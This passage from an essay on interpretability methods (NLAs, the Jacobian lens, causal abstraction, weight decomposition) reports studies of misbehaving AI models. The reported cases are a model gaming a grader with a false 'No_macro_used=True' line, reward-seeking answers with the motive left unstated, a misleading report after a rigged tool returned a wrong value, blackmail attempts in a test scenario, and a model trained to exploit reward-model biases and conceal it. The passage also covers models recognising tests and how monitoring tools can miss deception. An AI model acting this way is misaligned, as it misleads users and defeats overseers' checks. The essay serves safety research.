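where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's estimates give 0.15, the score is 0.7. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and without preparation the copies wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on examples from Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. A penalty during the later training keeps the verbalizer's wording close to this starting point.

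The unit of explanation is now a claim in free text. Relying on such claims assumes that whatever matters in an activation can be put into words, and that a description good enough to rebuild an activation is also true of it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reject the second assumption. They imagine a description whose first half gives the kind of word the activation responds to, such as "sorry", and whose second half gives the model's supposed purpose, to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a false claim that also has no effect on the reconstruction, would not change the score.

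The score can also give a verbalizer no reward for a true and informative claim. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The claim "it is horizontal" rules out two of them. But the remaining two point in opposite directions, so any estimate of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description.

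### A macro, a reward and a rigged tool

In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations referred to a grader and presented the line as a trick to mislead it, but the model's own text mentioned neither the grader nor the trick.

That is what a safety reviewer would hope to find, and it fits the behaviour. But the verbalizer is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. The false line looks suspicious to anyone who reads the script, so the verbalizer might have inferred the motive from an activation that encoded little more than the macro and that line.

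Another experiment tested a similar situation causally in Claude Opus 4.6. The system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always answered with an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The NLA's descriptions of Opus's activations mentioned that even numbers earned a reward and that this might be an alignment test.

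The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the results:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original).

Steering along Δ at that single token made odd answers more common than steering along a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. In another test, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" (and changing related words to match) in the description of a half-finished couplet changed the rhyme about half the time, but the vector may just have made the model more likely to say "mouse". The reward edit is better evidence because it only reversed the sign of the incentive.

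Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures a belief the model holds before it picks a number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector acts like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state would still influence the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs rather than a belief. The weaker reading seems right, because all three would respond to the edit in the same way. The behaviour is also fragile, since changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface.

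The third case looked like deception at first. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph supported this account. Latents for "ends in 91" were active from the original problem onwards and outweighed a latent for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The researchers concluded that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. The user still got a misleading report, but the fix would differ from a fix for scheming.

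The clearest success involved early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, and before the prompt contained anything obviously Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found such examples.

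### Signs that a model suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. In one test, an AI assistant learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and did not mention a test, but the NLA's description of one of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

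To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grader found a sign of awareness in any of their descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent on real conversations. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5 per cent, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

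The percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test, as the researchers also point out. If the 50 tokens were independent, signs of awareness in only 0.6 per cent of descriptions would produce a transcript rate of 26 per cent.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. Besides comparing tests with real use, they steered the model along a direction for "being tested", which they computed from prompts that did or did not say the model was being tested. On all six evaluations tested, steering towards this direction raised the measure and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same each time, though several differences were within the noise.

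Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The grader's examples support this objection. One description counted as showing awareness reads "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise a format without inferring that anyone is testing it. Steering is harder to explain this way because the prompts stay the same. But it shows that the verbalizer can detect a "being tested" direction after the researchers add it, and this doesn't establish that the model held such a belief beforehand.

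The method also missed suspicions that the model wrote down. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which Opus openly stated its suspicion, mostly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention suspicion. The absence of suspicion from NLA descriptions is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

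### An audit for a hidden objective

The hidden-objective audit had a known right answer because researchers had trained the objective into the model. They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fake documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases shared by the reward models that score AI responses in training. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind the odd behaviours.

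Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and under 3 per cent of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't help. They had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a reward model's bias. When the agent could search the pretraining data, which contained the fake documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

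This is a real improvement in a hard setting, although the agent still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. It is less clear that the NLA's description of the motive came from the activations. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had in effect been trained on the fake documents too, and its mention of the Oxford study could have come from that training. However, the output of NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation also affects what the verbalizer writes.

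Other experiments used verbalizers that had never learned the secret. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers trained on four ordinary models described activations from versions later trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. However, a verbalizer could infer a word such as "moon" from the hints if the activation encoded enough of them. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues described the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's, which should remove much of what comes from the text. They still recovered the word for most of the altered models.

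### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false claims about the text. One description for the couplet about a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Another, for a passage on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often right than isolated ones. They recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

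How often descriptions are wrong depends on the NLA and on what counts as an error. Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in their descriptions. Some of these claims could still be true of the activation, for instance if the model was predicting a name that hadn't appeared yet, but many are wrong. In one case the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and a similar NLA produced three other names.

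The same descriptions were informative enough that a language model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options 97 to 99 per cent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction will make the claims more accurate. Lek and colleagues' alternative training method, which rewards information that doesn't affect the usual score, limited the increase in false claims but doesn't directly reward truth.

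*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows why false details barely lower the reconstruction score. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in a released NLA's descriptions to something false, one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction, though the test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Paraphrasing a description barely changed the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it, so most of the score seems to come from the general topic.

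Dingeto also found private codes in artificial data, where he knew exactly what each activation contained. These codes were false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their own NLAs for such codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so codes don't seem to be a serious problem in those NLAs yet, but the researchers expect that much more training could produce them.

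Researchers can check an invented quotation against the text, but they have no comparable way to check an invented motive. Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to confirm findings by another method works best where it is least needed, because production models come with no record of their hidden objectives. This is a little too pessimistic, since the language-switching hypothesis led researchers to training data that anyone could inspect. But a model's suspicion may be impossible to confirm if it never affects an output and has no obvious source in the training data.

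### Human categories in fluent text

SAEs and NLAs both rely on human categories, since people choose the labels for an SAE's latents. But in an SAE, the label is separate from the latent. An analyst who doubts the label "deception" can ignore it, reread the texts that activate the latent, and write a better label. In an NLA, the wording is itself the unit of explanation, so an analyst who doubts it has no unlabelled unit to reexamine.

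Fluent text also hides what is missing. In an attribution graph, an error node represents any part of an activation that the graph fails to account for. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, but its description reads as if it were complete. Ordinary verbs also add assumptions that are easy to miss. "The model is trying to mislead the grader" implies that the model represents a grader, that the false line is aimed at this grader, and that the model has an intention. The evidence for each of these may be quite different.

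Many of the categories come from the examples used to start the training. Opus 4.5 wrote these examples when asked what a model must be "thinking about", and the descriptions keep their style of short paragraphs with headings through the end of training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test in which the starting examples were deliberately implausible statements. Lek and colleagues report that different starting examples led to similar reconstruction accuracy, but the descriptions differed in plausibility. If so, researchers can't use the reconstruction score to tell which set of categories is right.

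Anthropic encourages a literal reading by describing the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", though it warns in the same announcement that descriptions can be wrong. NLAs introduce human categories less visibly than dictionaries do, but they can combine words into hypotheses that no dictionary has an entry for. A researcher who asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" might get a plausible guess, whereas the NLA's description mentioned Russian unprompted.

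### What the model can put into words

In the July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied the assumption that everything important can be put into words. They take their framework from a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing goes on without that information.

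They looked for something similar in Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it averages how small changes in an activation affect the final layer, at the same position and later ones, over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer.

Combining J with the model's output step gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Each direction represents a readiness to output that token, now or later. About 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time in the middle layers. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of activation space that combinations of a few of these directions can reach.

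The J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then tried to replace it with another. Only 6 to 7 per cent of a typical concept vector's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part alone put the new item among the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest at the same strength.

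Other tasks used the same information without going through the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
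| Does the passage switch language partway through? (One sentence is in French) | Yes | Yes |

An experiment on line breaks had a similar result. Altering the number directions changed the model's reported line length from 46 characters to 65, but it didn't change where the model broke the line. Line breaking normally uses the character count, but it doesn't depend on the form in which the model reports that count when prompted.

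NLAs rebuild 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in activations from text alone, so the J-space figure of under 10 per cent doesn't show that the rest can't be put into words. The two figures come from different models and baselines, and they measure different things. The J-space figure covers what a short list of single tokens can capture, in the form the model uses for its own reports. An NLA's description can run to hundreds of tokens, quote the text and mention its grammar, and the reconstructor can work out much of what the description leaves out. An outside reader can therefore describe much that the model isn't ready to report. Neither figure measures how much of the model's computation can be put into words, because a small part of the variance can matter a great deal.

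The paper adds a safety-relevant causal test that the NLA study lacked. In 180 runs of a blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test in 71 per cent and never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model wrote of suspecting a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. This is good evidence that recognising the scenario as artificial held back some bad behaviour, but this recognition was far from the only restraint, since the model still declined in the large majority of runs.

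The lens also complicates the case of the rigged tool. In apparently the same or a very similar scenario, "hiding" ranked highly before the tool returned its result, and "secret" did immediately after the wrong result appeared. The NLA had shown references to deception only once the model gave its answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, and that might explain "secret" too. But something like concealment appears earlier with the lens than with the NLA, so the innocent explanation is less certain than the attribution graph alone suggests.

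The lens can name only concepts that have a single-token name, and a list of words, like a plain sum of directions, doesn't show how the concepts fit together. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the original paper. Their question about consciousness is a separate one, because a model could have a workspace of this kind whether or not it is conscious.

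For an auditor, the more pressing problem is behaviour that bypasses the workspace. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that misbehaviour could become automatic if training reinforces it enough, as seems to have happened with line-breaking. A model that had learned to please a grader automatically might do so without "grader" ever appearing in the lens.

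## Whether any choice of unit avoids assumptions

Each kind of unit in the earlier cases came with an idea of what features look like and how they combine:

| Unit | Who or what fixes the list | Assumed form of a feature | Assumed way of combining | Typical mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superpixel | A segmentation algorithm or a person | A connected region of the image | Contributions add up | A tint or texture covers the whole image |
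| Token | The developers' vocabulary | A property of one word | One total, divided among the words | The evidence is a relation between two words |
| Sentence of written reasoning | The model, as it writes | A step stated in words | Each step leads to the next | The model never writes the step down |
| Neuron | The network's architecture | One number with one meaning | Each neuron does its own job | Several concepts share a neuron |
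| Concept vector | The analyst who names the concept and picks examples | A single direction | Directions add up | The examples share some other property |
| SAE latent | Training, once someone has set the dictionary's size and sparsity | A direction that is rarely active | A few positive amounts add up | A general latent is silent where a narrower one is active |
| Transcoder latent | Training, with the same settings | A direction to read and directions to write | Weighted links form a chain | One latent replaces several steps |
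| Text description | A verbalizer trained from chosen examples | A claim that fits into English | As sentences do | A fluent claim is false or unsupported |

Researchers have often responded to a mismatch by proposing another unit, which has brought its own assumptions. One way to avoid this would be to let a unit take any form and judge it only by experiment.

### An algorithm that fits any network

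Causal abstraction comes close to this. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm for a task and tests whether each of its variables corresponds to something inside the network. For the Dallas question, the algorithm has two steps, from city to state and from state to capital. To test for the "state" variable, the researcher runs the network on Dallas and on Oakland, then copies the activations thought to hold the state from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the network has behaved as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

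The state may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first applies an alignment map φ, a reversible calculation that rewrites the activation h as a new list of the same length. Some entries in the new list stand for the state. The swap is then

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with its state entries replaced by those of φ(h₂)),

where h₂ is the activation from the other run. Choosing a kind of map amounts to choosing a unit. If the map changes nothing, the units are neurons. If it only rotates the activation, they are directions. A non-linear map allows almost any shape.

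Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limits on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer
- at every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order
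- the network solves the task

A small example gives the idea. Suppose a network has simply memorised the capital for each of four cities. Its activation is different for each city, so a map can relabel the four activations:

| City | New label for its activation | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | (Texas, 1) | Austin |
| Houston | (Texas, 2) | Austin |
| Oakland | (California, 1) | Sacramento |
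| San Jose | (California, 2) | Sacramento |

Changing Texas to California in the label for Dallas gives (California, 1), which corresponds to the activation for Oakland, so the network answers "Sacramento". The algorithm with a state variable gets a perfect score, although the network only looks up cities in a list and the geography came from the map. By the same reasoning, a strong enough decoder could recover any other function of the city from these activations, such as the number of vowels in its name, whether or not the network uses it.

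Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, called indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and then has Kristi give something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Of the Pythia language models they tested, only the larger ones had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. Such models can't do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem.

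In a simpler task, a small network had to compare two pairs of items and decide whether both pairs matched or both differed. With linear maps, accuracy dropped in the network's third layer, which seemed to show where the network stores the comparisons. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. For one proposed algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer directly, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

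Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss whatever the network stores in some other form, while a powerful non-linear map can fit algorithms that the network doesn't run. They found no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, and recommend deciding case by case. Linear maps followed one Pythia model's growing ability more closely during training, but the researchers admit they can't turn this into a formal argument for linearity.

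Their experiments partly address this problem by testing the map on sentences with names it hadn't seen in training. Accuracy on these sentences was low. A map that works only for names it was trained on has probably learned something about those names, not about how the model handles names in general.

### What can justify a limit on the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the main reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, and it also relies on generalisation. They accept the theorem, and even accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map fits. Such a map lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. For one fixed behaviour of one network at one time, they think little more could be required.

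But researchers usually also want to know what a model will do with new inputs or after more training. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can judge whether two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces, show the same relation. If the child has a general representation of sameness, the ability should extend to arrows pointing up or down. An explanation supports that prediction only if its "sameness" variable corresponds to something the child would also use for arrows. A limit on the map is therefore justified when it picks out representations that play this role in generalisation. A causal role on familiar inputs isn't enough, because unrestricted maps can provide that too.

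This seems right, and it makes the choice of map partly testable. In the four-cities example, a researcher could teach the network that an unfamiliar town is in Texas and then ask for the capital of the state containing it. A network that works out the state as an intermediate step should answer "Austin", while one that memorised a list has no entry for the town. But someone still has to decide which new inputs matter, since a map could pass on new cities and fail on prompts that encourage deception.

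Geiger and colleagues expect the right limit to differ between kinds of system and task, and don't claim that it is always linearity. But they point out that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form. This is weaker support for linear maps than it sounds, because most of the studies they cite looked only for linear maps. They also write that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty learning the non-linear maps, but this is true only for the algorithm that copies the first item.

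### True units or useful tools

Researchers who accept some limit on the map can still disagree about what the resulting units are. Realists hold that a network has true units, which researchers will find with better methods, while pragmatists treat units as tools and think the right one depends on the task. Barez and colleagues describe a similar split in research aims between ambitious interpretability, which seeks complete and faithful circuits, and pragmatic interpretability, which seeks useful interventions without waiting for full understanding.

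The realist can point to failures that went away when researchers improved the method. Nested training nearly eliminated feature absorption in one comparison, which suggests that absorption was a fault in the earlier SAEs rather than a sign that there were no real features to find. Some explanations have also held up under interventions that could easily have refuted them, as the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

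Barez and colleagues describe a case that both realists and pragmatists can use. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes ordinary addition. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and gave a broader one that covers them. Realists can see this as progress towards the truth, while pragmatists can point out that careful reverse engineering of a very small network needed revising twice, and that the evidence for the first explanation did not show it was incomplete.

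The realist view would lose support if the lists kept diverging as methods improved. The clearest case would be two different lists that reconstruct the activations and predict the effects of every intervention equally well, on both old and new inputs. The differences between today's SAEs don't settle the question, because all of these SAEs leave out part of the activation.

The best argument for the pragmatic view is that imperfect units have often been good enough. Superpixels helped researchers see that a classifier relied on snow, and simple probes can be good lie detectors. The view also lets researchers do useful work without first settling what a feature is. It would be harder to defend if one set of units turned out to be best for prediction, editing and monitoring, including on tasks nobody had in mind when choosing it. That would suggest the units match something in the model.

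Pragmatists also need a way to tell whether a tool has worked. This is easy for a classifier of skin lesions with known diagnoses, but much harder for a search for hidden deception, because finding nothing could mean either that the model is honest or that the tool is poor.

### Why a complete dictionary may not exist

Even a realist needn't believe that one dictionary could list everything. Suppose a layer has a direction for yellow, (1, 0), and one for sour, (0, 1), and the model represents a lemon as (0.6, 0.8). A later part of the network retrieves where lemons grow by reading along the lemon direction, which gives 1. Another part predicts that someone will pull a face by reading along the sour direction, which gives 0.8. If something else reads along the yellow direction, the model uses all three directions.

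| Dictionary | Lemon | Yellow | Sour | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon only | 1 | – | – | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Attributes only | – | 0.6 | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| All three, at the values the network reads | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| All three, at half those values | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The third dictionary counts everything twice. The last dictionary rebuilds the activation correctly, but none of its values is the one that a later part of the network uses. All three features are ordinary directions that can be read off one at a time, but it is wrong to assume that the features, at their true strengths, add up to the activation.

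A critic could say that "lemon" is then just yellow plus sour, much like the "blue square" latents of oversized SAEs. A model that represented lemons this way would also have trouble with a green lemon. But if part of the network stores facts about lemons under that combination, an explanation limited to attributes has to list every attribute in it each time the model recalls such a fact, and a real model might use fifty attributes instead of two. This argument would be weaker if a single dictionary gave short and accurate accounts of everything that later layers read from an activation. No dictionary has done this so far, but current dictionaries might just be poor.

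A more radical doubt concerns the strong feature hypothesis, the view that a network's whole computation consists of directions with simple meanings, so that a long enough list of them would describe all of it. Many such directions clearly exist, but a model may also do things that no single direction represents. For example, an assistant might regularly mislead people because it has learned to leave out bad news in one kind of conversation, to flatter in another, and to answer only the literal question in a third. A safety reviewer would care about this pattern, even though no direction in the network would represent deception.

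This doubt would weaken if removing one direction stopped all three habits, even in conversations unlike those used to find it. The single direction that broadly suppressed refusal is some evidence of this kind, but the examples used to compute it covered the same kinds of refusal.

Even where features exist, people may have no words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in 2025 that human vocabulary may lack the terms needed to understand AI. The non-robust features of image classifiers are probably the best example, since people can't see them. The case is less clear for language models, and it would weaken if descriptions in ordinary words predicted almost exactly when a unit is active and what changing it does, on examples the describer hadn't seen. Current descriptions are much less accurate than that, but a bad description can also result from a bad unit rather than missing words.

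### Parts of the weights

The lemon problem arises from dividing an activation into parts that add up to it. Researchers could instead divide the weights, the fixed numbers that the network multiplies activations by. One part of the weights could then detect "lemon" and another "sour", and the two parts would not have to add up to the activation.

A layer's weights form a matrix W that turns an input x into Wx. Parameter decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

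W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder.

Each part computes v · x, the strength of x along direction v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. The number of parts can exceed the number of rows or columns in W, so the method can handle superposition.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, used an earlier version of the method to locate parts of GPT-2 Small that correspond to golf and basketball. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed every layer of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A second network estimates how important each part is at each token. Training rewards this network for marking few parts as important, and requires that the rest can be switched off, fully or partly, in any combination without changing the model's output.

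The phrase "in any combination" matters because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part raises an answer's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so both count as important. Testing every combination would take too long, so Bushnaq and colleagues try random ones and search for the most damaging ones.

This requirement should also discourage splitting. An SAE can replace one broad latent with many narrow ones because the inactive ones contribute nothing. Here the search can switch unneeded parts back on, so many near-duplicates would make the output too large. The results fit this reasoning. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times their usual figure, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, it grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.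 The steady count is impressive, but it doesn't prove that each run finds the same parts.

Parts of the weights can also be better units for explaining attention than its built-in units, the heads. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and researchers usually explain it head by head. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of parts that made the model attend to recent words through several heads at once. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

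The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the parts marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. When an SAE replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the equivalent figure was 10 per cent, though results from such different models are only roughly comparable. In a search for damaging combinations of parts, the divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160 (0 would mean no difference). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches wouldn't be desirable.

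They write that parts with all the properties they train for would be strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The method has assumptions of its own as well:

- A network uses only a few of its mechanisms on any one input.
- Each mechanism consists of parts that read one direction and write one direction.
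- A part is unimportant if switching it off barely changes the final output, which requires a decision about how much change to tolerate.

The second assumption already fits some parts poorly. They seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation pointed along v and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, object that weights alone don't determine how to divide them into parts. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged could consist of one part for each number, or of one part that reads and writes along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another along (−0.8, 0.6). Both pairs add up to the same matrix. Cao and colleagues therefore learn a sparse dictionary of activations together with the parts of the weights, and each dictionary entry also switches one part on or off.

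They compared the two approaches on one matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. With their method, the language model succeeded 57 per cent of the time for Qwen-3-8B and 62 per cent for Gemma 2 2B. With the weights-only method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it succeeded 22 and 20 per cent of the time. The weights-only method therefore scored at or barely above chance on the larger models, at least when a competing team ran it.

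In doing this, Cao and colleagues bring back the assumptions of SAEs. They also drop the requirement that unneeded parts can be switched off in any combination, because it gave mixed or worse results, but that requirement was the main protection against splitting. Another of their tests measured whether removing parts of the weights changed the intended activation features more than other features. Their method did well, but the features came from a separately trained SAE, which also assumes sparse directions, so the test favors methods that share that assumption.

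### When two units agree

Since every unit assumes something, a natural check seems to be whether methods that use different units agree. How much their agreement adds depends on whether they would make the same mistakes. Suppose a method finds a certain step 80 per cent of the time when the step is real and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the step is real by four. If a second method has the same error rates but its errors are independent, a positive result from it multiplies the odds by four again, for a total factor of sixteen. But if the second method repeats the first one's findings 80 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong, its agreement doesn't change the odds.

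Two SAEs with different random seeds can easily share mistakes such as feature absorption, because both are trained with the same sparsity penalty. SAEs and transcoders differ more, but both are trained to use only a few active directions at a time. Language models also often write the labels for both, so agreement between their labels could come from the labeller.

Cao and colleagues report a more useful case of agreement. In 2022, Wang and colleagues examined whole attention heads to explain how GPT-2 Small does the IOI task. Cao and colleagues later decomposed the model's weights without using labels from that work, and found parts with matching roles in the same heads. One part responded to repeated names, and another to a word that follows a name. Both fed a later head already known to help the model avoid the repeated name. When the researchers removed one pair of parts from that head's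 weights, the attention pattern behind this effect largely disappeared.

The removal is the strongest part of this evidence because it tests the model itself, not only the descriptions. The match between descriptions is weaker evidence because the researchers already knew the earlier circuit, so they knew which heads to inspect and what to look for. The matching groups found for the Dallas prompt in Haiku and Llama had the same weakness. In a fairer comparison, one team would finalize its account of a behaviour before seeing the other team's, and both would then predict the effects of interventions that neither had tried.

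Agreement between methods is informative only if they could have disagreed, which is why such predictions are needed. Non-linear maps, for example, fitted the IOI algorithm perfectly to networks with random weights, so any number of them could agree with Wang and colleagues about the algorithm without adding evidence.

Two methods can also miss the same thing. If an SAE and a transcoder both show no sign of deception, the model may be honest, or it may deceive in a way that neither dictionary has a feature for. A probe, an analysis of the weights and a behavioural test would be a better check than a third dictionary, because they are less likely to miss deception for the same reason.
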